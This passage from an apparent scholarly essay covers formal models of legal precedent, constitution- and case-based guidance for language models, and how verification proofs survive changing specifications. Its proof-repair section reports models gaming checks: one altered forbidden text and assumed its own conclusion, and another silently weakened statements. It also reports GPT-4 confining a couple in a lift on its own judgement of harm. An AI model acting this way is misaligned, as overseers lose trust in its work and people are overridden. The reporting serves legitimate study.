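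The two models agree whenever a court relies on every factor that favoured the winner, as in the original example. When the court relies on fewer factors, the precedent constrains more later cases under the reason model. That is usually an advantage, but it depends on judges choosing their reasons carefully. If the first court had relied on foreseeable injury alone, shops that gave a warning would have had to pay even where no affordable precaution existed.

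### Settled cases stay settled

Five factors, each present or absent, give 32 possible fact situations. The next table shows in how many of them the reason model determines the outcome as courts add decisions consistent with the earlier ones.

| Decision added | Shop must pay | Shop must win | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Shop pays despite a warning, because the injury was foreseeable and the precaution cheap | 4 | 0 | 28 |
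| Shop wins in the emergency case, because of the emergency | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Shop pays a child hurt in an emergency despite a warning, because the injury was foreseeable, the precaution cheap and the victim a child | 6 | 8 | 18 |

Some combinations that no precedent has settled, such as a claim with nothing in its favour, would be easy to decide in practice.

As courts add decisions, the number of open situations can only fall or stay the same. Suppose the existing decisions require the shop to pay on certain facts, meaning that any ruling for the shop would conflict with an earlier decision. That earlier decision stays in the case base when courts add more, so a ruling for the shop is still not allowed.

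The new decisions cannot rule out both outcomes if the case base is consistent. Suppose a ruling for the customer conflicted with an earlier decision for the shop, and a ruling for the shop conflicted with an earlier decision for the customer, even if each ruling relied on every factor available to it. The two earlier decisions would then conflict with each other, making the case base inconsistent. Since some outcome must therefore be available, the shop must still pay.

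### A partial definition that a machine can check

A computer can apply the test for conflicts by comparing lists. It needs a record of which factors were present in each case, which reason the court gave and who won. It does not need a general definition of harm or a formula for how much weight a warning carries. If the precedents do not settle a case, the computer can report that the case is open.

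Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, make the connection to complete definitions precise. They consider functions that label every possible fact situation as a win for one side, a win for the other, or undecided. If either side wins on some facts, it must still win when it gains factors or its opponent loses them. They prove that a case base is consistent exactly when at least one such function agrees with all the decisions in it.

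A case base leaves many definitions of harm available. Each decision can eliminate some of them, and courts need not choose among the rest until a dispute requires it. The set of allowed histories that a verifier uses leaves no case undecided, because every history is either in the set or outside it.

Morello and Ciabattoni, in *A Bayesian View of the Result Model* (2025), suggest using precedents to guide machines. They imagine a robot whose users answer questionnaires about particular situations. The answers serve as precedents for the robot's later decisions, and it can explain a decision by citing them. But the robot must also act in open cases, where the precedents do not determine a decision.

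### Choosing the factors

Someone must first list the factors, and may leave some out, as the German drafters did when they listed protected interests. If the list omits "the victim was blind", the model treats her case as identical to that of a sighted customer who ignored the notice. Engineers can add the factor later, but they would have to check whether it was also present in old cases whose records did not mention it.

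Someone must also decide whether each factor is present. In the model, "cheap precaution" is simply present or absent, but a court may need something like the Hand formula to decide what counts as cheap. It may also have to decide whether a notice in English counts as a warning to a customer who cannot read it. In the model, each factor also always favours the same side, though a warning notice could help the customer by proving that the shop knew about the puddle.

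Precedents can help with some of these questions. Horty applies his theory to terms with open texture, so that earlier decisions about what counts as a vehicle would constrain a court that has to classify a toy car. Other researchers arrange factors in a hierarchy. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), which evaluates language models' legal reasoning, relates the factors in each case to a hierarchy of legal concepts. In the shop example, "notice on the door" and "assistant shouted" could both support the intermediate conclusion "the customer was warned". A court could then follow precedents on what counts as a warning separately from precedents on how much a warning matters. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *Rule-based Classifier Models*, combine a hierarchy of factors with information about courts and dates. Someone still has to identify the facts at the bottom of any such hierarchy.

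Many facts are also matters of degree. If a shop had to pay for leaving a spill on the floor for ten minutes, the case against a shop that left one for fifteen is stronger, but a factor called "left for a long time" cannot express this difference. Models with dimensions replace such factors with scales. In *Modifying the reason model*, Horty found that his original definition seems to extend naturally to scales but then requires a more refined ranking of reasons.

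Factors are less suitable where courts mainly interpret statutes. Araszkiewicz (2024), in *Case Frames and Case-Based Arguments in Statutory Interpretation*, describes a Polish company's dispute with the tax authority over a tax exemption. They disagreed about the words "incurring the cost", which the authority took to mean actually incurring it. In 2011 Poland's Supreme Administrative Court held that recording the cost in the company's books was enough. A list of factors for each side would omit what the court decided, so Araszkiewicz records the disputed words, the interpretations the court accepted and rejected, and the arguments for them.

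### When precedents conflict

Morello and Ciabattoni identify three reasons why real courts decide cases inconsistently. Judges have different values, a single judge may decide borderline cases differently on different days, and a badly designed factor may hide a real difference between cases. In American decisions about drug searches, for instance, they found that one factor, "vehicle contents suggest drugs", covered both a strong smell of marijuana and a faint one.

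Under Horty's basic rule, a single existing conflict between precedents would rule out every new decision, because no new decision could make an inconsistent case base consistent. Horty suggested that courts should instead avoid adding new inconsistencies, and Canavotto worked out the consequences of this suggestion in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (2022).

In an adaptation of one of her examples, the first court made the shop pay an adult customer despite a warning. Another court then heard a case with the same factors plus an emergency and ruled for the shop because of the warning alone, which conflicts with the first decision. If a child now slips in a shop with a warning and no emergency, the shop must pay. A ruling for the shop would contradict the first decision, and the second decision cannot justify it because the customer's side was weaker there,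 with no child involved.

The first decision had settled what a court must do for another adult in the first victim's position. After the inconsistent decision, each outcome contradicts one precedent and is supported by another, so the court may choose either. Settled cases are therefore sure to stay settled only while courts follow the constraint.

Canavotto proves that even when precedents conflict, at least one outcome is always allowed, so a court never faces contradictory obligations. She also shows that a computer can check a proposed decision without examining every combination of factors. With 40 factors there are about a trillion pairs of opposing reasons, but if the case base has 500 decisions for each side, her method needs at most 1,500 comparisons. When both outcomes contradict some precedents, she suggests preferring a decision that contradicts fewer of them and is supported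 by at least as many.

Counting precedents ignores which court set them and when. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) adds the hierarchy of courts and the order of decisions. It excludes cases overruled by a court with the authority to do so, and cases decided in ignorance of a binding precedent. Their *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) develops a formal logic for these relationships. If precedents still conflict, the more recent decision of the higher court should prevail under this logic.

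So if the Court of Appeal had decided the first shop case and a county court had decided the conflicting one, a High Court judge could ignore the county court's decision, because county court decisions do not bind her. The model can also treat decisions from the same day or week as simultaneous, because a judge cannot follow reasons that have not yet been published.

In the 2024 model, the UK Supreme Court is bound by its own decisions unless special conditions apply, whereas in the main example in the 2025 paper it is not. Both are reasonable simplifications, since the court usually follows its own decisions but can depart from them. The choice affects which precedents bind, so someone who knows the legal system has to make it before a computer can resolve any conflicts.

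Overruling a decision can also reopen settled cases. If a higher court overruled the first shop decision after all three in the earlier table had been decided, a shop that had given a warning would no longer automatically have to pay an adult. It would still have to pay a child if the injury was foreseeable and the precaution cheap, because the third decision also covers that situation. A computer can find every such change by removing the overruled decision and repeating the check.

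### A test on 201 American decisions

Most work on these models is theoretical, but in *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray tested several versions of the result model on 201 American court opinions. Each concerned whether police had enough suspicion to keep a driver at the roadside for a drug investigation. Annotators had recorded which of 18 factors, such as nervous behaviour or inconsistent answers, were present. All the factors favoured the prosecution, which won about 62 per cent of the cases.

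The researchers repeatedly used 80 per cent of the cases as precedents and tried to predict the rest. The strict method made a prediction only if all applicable precedents agreed. The majority method counted the precedents on each side. Two other methods first measured each precedent's reliability, meaning how often courts had reached the outcome it required. One turned these reliabilities into votes, and the other combined them as odds.

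When precedents are weighed by their odds, one strong precedent can outweigh several weak ones. Suppose courts followed one precedent for the driver in nine out of ten relevant cases, and each of two precedents for the prosecution in six out of ten. If the two sides win equally often overall, the driver's precedent gives odds of 9 to 1, and the prosecution's two precedents together give odds of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1. The driver should win, although the majority method would favour the prosecution because it has more precedents.

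The table compares these methods with a random forest, a standard machine-learning technique. The score, macro-F1, accounts for false predictions and missed cases, gives both outcomes equal weight, and has a maximum of 1. The last column counts no answer as a prediction that the prosecution wins.

| Method | Cases with a prediction | Score on those cases | Score on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict agreement | 68.7% | 0.841 | 0.733 |
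| Majority of precedents | 82.9% | 0.786 | 0.751 |
| Votes weighted by reliability | 85.9% | 0.780 | 0.750 |
| Odds based on reliability | 85.9% | 0.783 | 0.754 |
| Random forest | 100% | 0.740 | 0.740 |

Morello and colleagues conclude that the precedent methods perform about as well as machine learning and are easier to explain. Their conclusion seems fair. The best precedent method leads the random forest by less than 0.014, and each test has only about 40 cases, so the lead means little. The method that combines odds is easier to explain because an average of 2.5 precedents can justify a prediction, whereas a random forest's predictions cannot be traced to particular decisions.

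The strict method's results are more informative about the theory. If courts had always followed the result model, every prediction from agreeing precedents would have been correct, and the score would have been 1 instead of 0.841. Courts therefore sometimes departed from what the recorded precedents required. Crude factors may explain some of these departures. Morello and Ciabattoni suspect that differences between jurisdictions explain many of the conflicts. The strict method gave no answer in nearly a third of cases.

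The test made the task easier in two ways. First, the annotators identified factors from the courts' own analysis, and a judge who has already decided to rule for the police may describe the driver as more nervous. A machine that had to find the factors in raw evidence would probably do worse. Second, the data had no dates, so the methods could use later decisions to predict earlier ones.

### Do precedents bind only as rules?

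Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin argue that a precedent can bind a later court only if the earlier court laid down a rule, and that comparisons between cases don't constrain judges. According to a review of their book *Demystifying Legal Reasoning*, they think judges reason as everyone else does, by making moral judgements, gathering evidence and deducing conclusions from authoritative rules. On their view, a judge without a rule looks for the best decision in the case before her and treats an earlier decision as one more fact to consider. If the earlier court did lay down a rule, she must apply it wherever it fits, unless she has the authority to overrule it.

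On this view, the first shop decision laid down a rule that a shop must pay if the injury was foreseeable and a precaution was cheap. The rule covers the emergency case, so a court that excuses the shop has changed the law, however it describes its decision. If later courts can rewrite a rule whenever they dislike the result, the rule does not seem to constrain them.

Joseph Raz, drawing on the work of A. W. B. Simpson, had already argued that a later court may change a precedent's rule only by narrowing it, and only if the new rule still supports the outcome of every earlier case that relied on the old one. The court in the emergency case could therefore add "unless staff were dealing with an emergency", but not "unless there was a warning", because that would reverse the first case. Nor could it substitute "if the victim was a child", because that would extend the rule to children whose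 injuries nobody could have foreseen.

Why should a court accept these conditions if it believes it can improve a rule? Horty replies in his 2025 book that the conditions are equivalent to the reason model. A court can reach a decision by narrowing earlier rules in the permitted way exactly when that decision is consistent with the ranking of reasons in earlier cases. A judge who accepts her predecessors' priorities must therefore observe both conditions, but she can still respond to a factor they did not consider. Horty argued earlier, in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, that courts can be seen as building a shared ranking of reasons one case at a time.

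Horty also shows that the reason model can be restated using rules that allow exceptions. His disagreement with Alexander and Sherwin is therefore partly about whether the rules in precedents must be strict.

His reply shows that distinguishing is compatible with real constraint, but the constraint is weaker than that of a strict rule. In the shop example, the strict rule settles eight of the 32 fact situations, and the reason model settles four of those eight. This ratio doubles with each additional factor that favors the shop and was absent from the precedent. With ten such factors in total, the strict rule would settle 1,024 times as many situations as the reason model.

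However, the four extra situations that the strict rule settles in the example are all emergencies, which the first court never considered. The rule gives shops more notice by deciding these cases without considering their circumstances, and Hart objected to fixed definitions because they decide cases this way. For recording what courts have decided, the reason model is more accurate.

Some courts also deliberately avoid setting precise rules. *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?* (Stevens 2020) discusses Dillon v. Legg, a California case in which a mother and sister claimed for emotional distress after seeing a car kill a child. The court chose to set a precedent without giving determinate guidance on how to apply it later. Such a case is hard to explain on the view that precedents bind only through rules. The result model can still accommodate it, since that model uses only the facts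 and the outcome.

Alexander and Sherwin's objection still mostly holds outside the formal model, where judges have no fixed list of factors. A lawyer can always find some difference between two accidents, even if it is only the colour of the floor tiles. In the model, the tiles cannot distinguish a case because they are not on the list, but a judge in court has to decide that they are irrelevant, and Horty's equivalence result gives no method for deciding this.

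## Written principles and decided cases as guidance for language models

Formal models of precedent work only after someone reduces each dispute to a list of factors. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read a description of the dispute itself. It can also respond to the words "reasonable care", which a verifier cannot. Developers can therefore guide it with the written principles and decided cases that lawyers use, and change the guidance by editing text. However, they can no longer prove how the system will behave, because nobody can deduce from an English sentence what a model trained on it will do.

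### From a principle to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Developers must then train it to give the answers they want. The standard method was to pay people to compare pairs of answers and train the model to give more of the kind they preferred. This takes tens of thousands of comparisons, and outsiders cannot easily tell what values the comparisons reflect as a whole.

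In 2022 the AI company Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaces many of these comparisons with a written list of principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. For example, a shop assistant might ask a chatbot what to add to bleach to remove a floor stain.

1. Developers start with a model that tries to help with any request, including harmful ones. It might suggest ammonia.
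2. A copy of the model receives this answer and one principle, picked at random, and writes a critique. If the principle is about avoiding harm, the critique might point out that bleach and ammonia give off a toxic gas.
3. The original model rewrites its answer to meet the critique. Developers repeat steps 2 and 3 with other principles.
4. They train a new model on the rewritten answers, together with some ordinary helpful ones.
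5. The new model writes pairs of answers, and a judge model picks the one that better follows a randomly chosen principle.
6. Developers use these choices to train the new model further, so that it gives the preferred kind of answer more often.

People write the principles, but a model interprets them in steps 2 and 5. Its interpretation matters most when the principles are vague. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers used a single principle, roughly that the model should do what is good for humanity. The resulting model was better at detecting harmfulness than one trained on human comparisons, although specific principles gave developers more control over particular behaviour. But the researchers worried that the model's interpretation of the principle would come from its training text, in ways they could not easily trace.

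### A repository of cases

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed adding decided cases to the principles. The team, based at the University of Washington and supported by a grant from OpenAI, tried out the first stages on a chatbot that gives legal advice. They collected 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum. One came from the owner of a mobile game with millions of players, who sold the players' data and wanted a legal strategy.

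Twenty legal experts then met in six online workshops. They considered five kinds of response to each question, from a warning that it might violate the chatbot's content policy to a specific answer citing statutes, and named the facts that would affect their choice. For the game, these included whether children played it and whether its advertisers also collected data. OpenAI's GPT-4 used such facts to write new versions of the questions. In one version the advertisers collected nothing, in another they collected data for themselves, and in a third they shared it with the owner. In the last stage, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each response is, and correct any cases that make no sense.

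Feng and colleagues only sketched how a chatbot would use the case repository. A common method converts every text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. A program can then find the stored cases closest to a new question and give them, with people's ratings, to the model before it answers. If no stored case is close, the new question becomes a candidate for the repository.

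However, similarly worded questions can differ legally. Two questions about mobile games might differ only by a clause stating that most of the players are under thirteen, and a program comparing texts would score them as nearly identical. The experts' facts could correct for this, much as factors do in the formal models. But a rating from 1 to 5 records an outcome without a reason, so later users could not tell whether the children or the advertisers had determined the rating.

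Feng and colleagues reported no test of a model using the repository, and nobody had trained a model on it when Caputo wrote his article. Two members of the team, Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang, tested a related idea by showing past decisions to people and language models that had to apply a community's standards. This usually brought their judgements closer to the community's.

### Dworkin and Sunstein as guides

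Caputo argues that legal philosophers have already worked on the problems of both methods. He pairs Constitutional AI with Ronald Dworkin's theory of judging. Dworkin thought a judge facing an unclear case should first look for interpretations that fit past decisions, then choose the one that shows the law in its best moral light. In Caputo's comparison, learning from the training text corresponds to the first step, and the constitution guides the moral choice in the second.

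He acknowledges one important difference. Dworkin's judge rejects an interpretation that states no principle of justice, whereas a model learns whatever patterns its text contains, including prejudices. Another difference weakens the comparison more. A judge follows a precedent she dislikes because the court that set it had authority over her, but most internet text has no authority over anyone and only makes some of a model's answers more probable than others.

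Caputo's practical recommendations do not depend on the comparison. He wants constitutions to include higher-ranking principles for resolving conflicts between the others, especially to protect minorities. His example is an exercise in which about a thousand Americans proposed and voted on principles for a model. Caputo objects that the majority's choices would have governed everyone. But according to He and colleagues, a statement needed enough agreement within each of the opinion groups the organisers identified, which would have given minorities some protection.

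He connects the case repository to the work of Cass Sunstein, an American law professor who argued that judges reason mainly by analogy and can agree on a result without agreeing on a theory. People might agree, for example, that a chatbot should treat children's data differently, some because children cannot consent and others because parents should decide. But Sunstein also recognised that any two cases are alike in countless ways, so an analogy needs some principle to identify which similarities matter.

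In the 2023 proposal, experts supply that principle when they name the relevant facts. Caputo would replace them at this stage with members of the public, who would choose principles. A model would generate borderline cases, and people would decide those cases and could explain why. If people who had chosen different principles agreed on a case, it would become a fixed point for later analogies. Asking for explanations is clearly better than asking for ratings. Removing the experts is more doubtful, since a lawyer knows that some American states have privacy laws and a member of the public may not. Caputo says that only experiments can show which of these ideas would work.

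### Whether models read a principle alike

A small demonstration by He and colleagues shows how much can depend on the way a model interprets a rule. They told GPT-4 that it operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm. A deadly virus was spreading outside, and a couple wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 noted that imprisonment could also count as harm, then shut the couple in the lift. When told that sixteen hours had passed and that one of them was crying, it kept the doors closed but suggested contacting the building's managers. He and colleagues write that it eventually released them.

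Their main experiment used 56 principles adapted from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023. Five openly available models each had to say whether chatbot answers from real conversations complied with a principle. If a share p of the judges say yes, their disagreement is

D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

D is 0 when the models on a panel are unanimous, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 1 when they divide evenly. For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those principles, one on recognising a right to equality and the other on desiring only humanity's benefit, the share of conversations with a dissent was above 85 per cent.

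These numbers probably overstate the disagreement that would arise in training. Anthropic's principles asked which of two answers was better, and He and colleagues turned them into absolute requirements. A judge then has to decide whether a soup recipe "clearly" recognises a right to equality, and could reasonably say no, because the recipe never mentions equality, or yes, because nothing in the recipe denies it.

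More troublingly, verdicts on the equality principle depended much more on which model was judging than on which method of interpretation it had been told to use. He and colleagues also gave a single model twelve different methods, and its verdicts on this principle hardly changed. Yet the five models disagreed about the principle in most conversations.

### Two attempts to reduce disagreement

The twelve methods come from the canons that American judges use to interpret statutes. Under one canon, judges keep to the ordinary meaning of the words. Under another, they serve the purpose behind the words, and under a third, they assume that a list excludes whatever it does not mention. He and colleagues gave all five models the same method and tested it on the five principles with the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was generally at or near its highest when the models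 had no method, but no single method worked for every principle. Most methods helped with a principle about not making assumptions about the user. For the principle about humanity's benefit, all but one method created more disagreement in cases where the models had agreed than it removed in the others.

The other remedy was to rewrite the principles. A small model proposed new wording, and a larger one judged the conversations under all twelve methods. In the more successful version, the small model learned from a score that weighted agreement at 0.8 and closeness to the original text at 0.2. The table shows the best revisions of five principles, in shortened form.

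| Original: the response must... | Revised: the response must... | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
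| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

An average of 0.413 corresponds roughly to one of the twelve methods differing from the other eleven in every conversation, and an average of 0.033 to one differing in about 8 per cent of conversations.

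Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change of meaning in these revisions, but a lawyer might. The first revision replaces a duty to oppose torture with a duty not to condone it. A response unrelated to torture, such as a soup recipe, satisfies only the second duty, so some of the agreement comes from requiring less.

Revising principles to increase agreement can also badly distort their meaning. A version of the method that did not score revisions for staying close to the original text turned the principle on long-term risks into a requirement to include an original song or rhyme promoting safety, which is easy to check but has little to do with the future of humanity. He and colleagues accept that consistent judgements need not match what the author of a principle intended. They also used the same model as the judge during revision and in the final test,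 so other models may interpret the new wording differently.

### What the developers now publish

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its 2023 list with a much longer constitution. In it, Anthropic weighs the predictability of clear rules against the risk that they won't fit unforeseen cases, which was Carter's worry. Anthropic relies mostly on Claude's judgement, and explains its reasons so that Claude can apply them to new situations. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping people make biological weapons.

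The constitution suggests that Claude imagine the same message coming from a thousand different users and choose the best response to all of them. This resembles the Swiss instruction to decide as a legislator would. Where the document is unclear, Anthropic wants Claude to adopt the reading that makes it most coherent, in light of the text, Anthropic's explanations and its views on particular cases. Dworkin asked judges to do something similar.

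OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, looks more like a code. It ranks instructions by authority, from rules that no user can override down to defaults that any user can change. Many provisions come with short sample conversations that contrast a good answer with a bad one. Macaulay similarly attached illustrations to the provisions of his Indian Penal Code, hoping it would serve as both a statute book and a collection of decided cases. In both documents, the people who wrote the rules also decided the example cases, before any dispute arose.

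Both companies revise these documents themselves and expect to keep doing so. A model's earlier answers do not bind it later under either document.

### The comparison with courts

Caputo says that law and the training of AI models have the same structure, but Constitutional AI lacks most of what makes case law develop. Each side in a lawsuit has a reason to look for precedents that help it and to attack those that do not. In Constitutional AI training, a model applies one randomly chosen principle, and no one argues that a different principle matters more or that the chosen one does not apply.

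A court also publishes its reasons. A training run produces many judgements and blends them into the model's internal numbers, where nobody can find an individual decision. There is also no appeal. A user who thinks a chatbot wrongly refused a request can complain to the developer, but the developer wrote the principles and trained the model that applied them. Under Prussia's code, judges at least heard the parties before writing to the commission.

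Developers notice bad answers, rewrite the text and train again. This is closer to codification with frequent amendments than to common law. Developers can make these changes much faster than a legislature, and they can also retrain the model that applies the text, a power that lawmakers don't have over judges.

A case repository with published reasons would be closer to common law. A court could consider Winterbottom's claim only after he was injured, but a model can generate many hypothetical accidents for people to judge. This advantage over courts would be particularly useful for hazards too serious to learn about from experience. The repository would still miss accidents that neither the model nor the people guiding it produced.

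### Using the law that already exists

Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, would rather train AI systems on the law that courts and legislatures have already made. Lawyers usually think of law as a way to penalise systems that behave badly. Boeglin also wants to use it to teach systems how to behave, because statutes and decisions contain detailed answers about how one person should act on another's behalf.

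His main example is a user who asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on the day of a famous motor race, when a room costs $1,000. Agency law requires an agent to serve the person who hired it, so ChatGPT should not choose a worse hotel because it pays OpenAI a higher commission. Contract law has methods for interpreting brief instructions, which would help ChatGPT decide whether a cheaper room in nearby Indianapolis would do. Criminal law forbids blackmailing the hotelier for a discount, even if the user would not mind.

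This proposal has a good answer to who decides, because existing law comes with published reasons, appeals and elected legislatures, which a company's constitution lacks. Boeglin also argues that existing law is workable and that machines can learn it. But much of the law consists of standards such as reasonable care, which a model would still have to interpret, and different models might interpret them differently. The law is also least developed where AI is newest, as the chatbot suits illustrate.

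One likely objection Boeglin lists is that law is flawed and incomplete. A system trained on German law in 1936, for example, would have learned the National Socialist reading of "good morals". Developers who started from the law would therefore still need some principles of their own, and Boeglin's proposal seems better as a supplement to a constitution than as a replacement for one.

### What tests can establish

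Developers test a model to find out how well its guidance works, whether they use principles, cases or existing law. If they check 5,000 conversations and find no violation of a principle, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.06 per cent, provided that future conversations resemble the ones they tested. A model that has a million conversations a day could still violate the principle up to about 600 times a day.

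The figure also depends on the judge that decides what counts as a violation. Developers often use another language model as the judge, and the five judges in He and colleagues' experiment would have reported different rates for the same answers. A good result on one kind of task also doesn't reliably carry over to another. He and colleagues tested only ordinary chatbot conversations, which reveal little about how a model would apply the same principles while booking hotels or running a lift.

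## Changing the definition while keeping the guarantee

When developers rewrite a chatbot's guidance, they have to test the chatbot again, because the old results came from a model trained on different text. But a mathematical proof can stay fully valid after some changes to the definition of harm, and after others, engineers have to redo only a small part of it.

### When an old certificate survives

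Suppose engineers keep the specification as a series of dated versions. A₁ is the set of histories that the first version allows, and A₂ is the set that the second allows. H is again the set of histories that the system could produce in the world model, so a certificate for the first version proves that H ⊆ A₁. If the second version allows everything the first did, then

H ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₂,

and the certificate carries over without further work.

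If the second version forbids something that the first allowed, the old certificate is not enough, but only the newly forbidden histories, A₁ \ A₂, remain to be checked. The system meets the second version exactly when H contains none of them. For a probabilistic guarantee, if the chance of a history outside A₁ is at most ε and the chance of one in A₁ \ A₂ is at most δ, then the chance of a history outside A₂ is at most ε + δ.

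The cleaning robot's certificate put the daily chance of a customer stepping on an unmarked wet patch below one in ten million. If engineers can also prove that the daily chance of a customer tripping over one of its signs is below four in ten million, the robot meets a standard that limits the daily chance of either accident to five in ten million.

| What happens | Effect on the old certificate | What engineers must now prove |
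|---|---|---|
| A court accepts an employee standing by the puddle in place of a sign | It carries over | Nothing |
| A court holds a shop liable to a customer who tripped over a sign | It covers only part of the new standard | Customers are unlikely to trip over the signs |
| Engineers then make the robot put its signs somewhere else | It describes a robot that no longer exists | Both properties |
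| The shop lays tiles that dry more slowly | It describes a different floor | Both properties, unless the model already allowed for such tiles |

The last two rows change H instead of A. The certificate still holds after such a change if the new set of possible histories lies inside the old one, which is a practical reason to build a world model that errs toward including too many possible histories rather than too few.

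*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification establishes that a system meets its specification, and validation establishes that the specification and the system meet people's needs. After the ruling about the sign, the verification still holds but the validation does not.

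### Reusing part of a proof

Redoing a proof from scratch can take years of work. According to *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025), verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 22 person-years. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that seL4 has roughly 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of program, and that its maintainers have extended the proof as the program changed. AI agents can now write longer proofs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes one of 1.6 million lines for another small operating system, but checking it takes more computation with each rebuild.

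Engineers can save work by recording what each part of a proof depends on. *Learning to Formulate* (2026), which concerns the design of hardware and software for AI, describes a graph that links every proof to the definitions and assumptions it uses. After a change, a program rechecks the altered items and everything that relies on them. Engineers can keep the other proofs as long as the graph includes every dependency and none is circular.

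Changing one definition can change the meaning of theorems that do not mention it. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that keeps a number within a range, which is rewritten to behave differently when the range is empty. Every proof still passes, but the paper's tool flags six of seven earlier reviews to be repeated, including reviews of two theorems that never mention the function. Similarly, an engineer who changes the definition of "wet" may change what a theorem about adequate warnings establishes.

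Che and colleagues also tried the tool on 229 pairs of consecutive revisions of Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics. Only 118 of 12,898 simulated reviews (0.9 per cent) needed repeating. That is encouraging for ordinary edits, but most of a safety proof is likely to depend on its definition of harm, so changing that definition would affect a much larger share of reviews.

Many robots and cars rely on neural networks. Some verifiers check these networks by searching for a combination of internal states that could produce a forbidden output. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, store the combinations that a verifier has ruled out and reuse them in later searches of the same network. When they measured how much an image of a handwritten digit could change before a network might misread it, reuse cut the average time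 from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-fold speed-up. On a spacecraft docking problem, where the verifier split hard questions into smaller ones, the time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a 1.92-fold speed-up.

The stored results are guaranteed to hold only if the new search covers no inputs or forbidden outputs beyond those of the old one. When a court forbids something new, the search widens and engineers cannot rely on these results. The results help when engineers turn to a weaker property after failing to prove a stricter one or running out of time. A manufacturer could therefore start with the strictest standard that courts might plausibly adopt. A successful proof would remain valid after many later rulings, and a failed attempt would still save work on the weaker standard now in force.

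Another method stores regions of a network's intermediate values that a verifier has already proved safe. If a later query falls inside such a region, the verifier can stop early. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, find that this sometimes wastes time. For a network with L layers and stored regions at layer k, their estimate of the speed-up is in effect

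S = 1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L).

Here ρ is the share of queries that fall inside a stored region, and c is the time spent making and checking the regions, as a share of the normal verification time. If L is 10, k is 4 and c is 0.08, verification is 1.67 times as fast as verifying from scratch when 80 per cent of queries match, but slightly slower when only 10 per cent match. Match rates varied widely in practice. An improved method, which abandons stored regions where they are unlikely to help, was on average only 1.13 times as fast as an earlier reuse method.

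When engineers change the system, a proof can fail even though its conclusion is still true. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) reorganised short programs without changing what they did, for instance by moving code into a separate function, and then rechecked the old proofs. On average, 4.3 per cent of the proofs written by people still passed after such structural changes, as did between 13 and 27 per cent of those written by specialised AI models. Changing one name was enough to fix 51 of 54 eligible failures in the human proofs and 58 of 85 in the AI ones. In *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026), a first automatic repair gained about 0.46 theorems per extra second of computing, and later attempts gained 0.02 to 0.03. Repair rarely helped when a proof needed a different strategy.

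A model that repairs a proof may also change what the proof proves. *CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) reports 180 runs of a language model on broken proofs. The proof checker accepted 144 results, but in six of these the model had altered text it was not allowed to change. In one case it had added the desired conclusion as an assumption. Letting the model edit only the body of the proof prevented this, but successful repairs fell from 31 to 29 out of 36.

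*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes a model that silently weakened statements to make them easier to prove. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) uses the term "theory drift" for a build-up of small accepted edits that changes the task without anyone deciding to change it. Engineers should therefore lock the definition of harm before they let a model repair a safety proof, since the model could otherwise change that definition and in effect amend the law.

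### Letting precedents set the limits

A case base is also a specification that changes, but under Horty's reason model, settled situations stay settled as long as courts add only consistent decisions. Two policies for a machine follow from this, one cautious and one permissive. The argument for them is a short derivation from Horty's model, not a published theorem. *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto, 2023), a talk, makes a related proposal about how machines might acquire norms bit by bit.

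Let B be the present case base. N(B) is the set of fact situations in which B forces the verdict "not wrongful", and W(B) is the set in which it forces "wrongful". In any other situation, a court could rule either way. If courts extend B to a larger consistent case base B′, then

N(B) ⊆ N(B′) and W(B) ⊆ W(B′).

A cautious system acts only if every situation that might result is in N(B). Those situations are also in N(B′), so its conduct remains lawful whatever consistent decisions courts add. The set of histories the cautious policy allows can only grow, so a certificate for it carries over.

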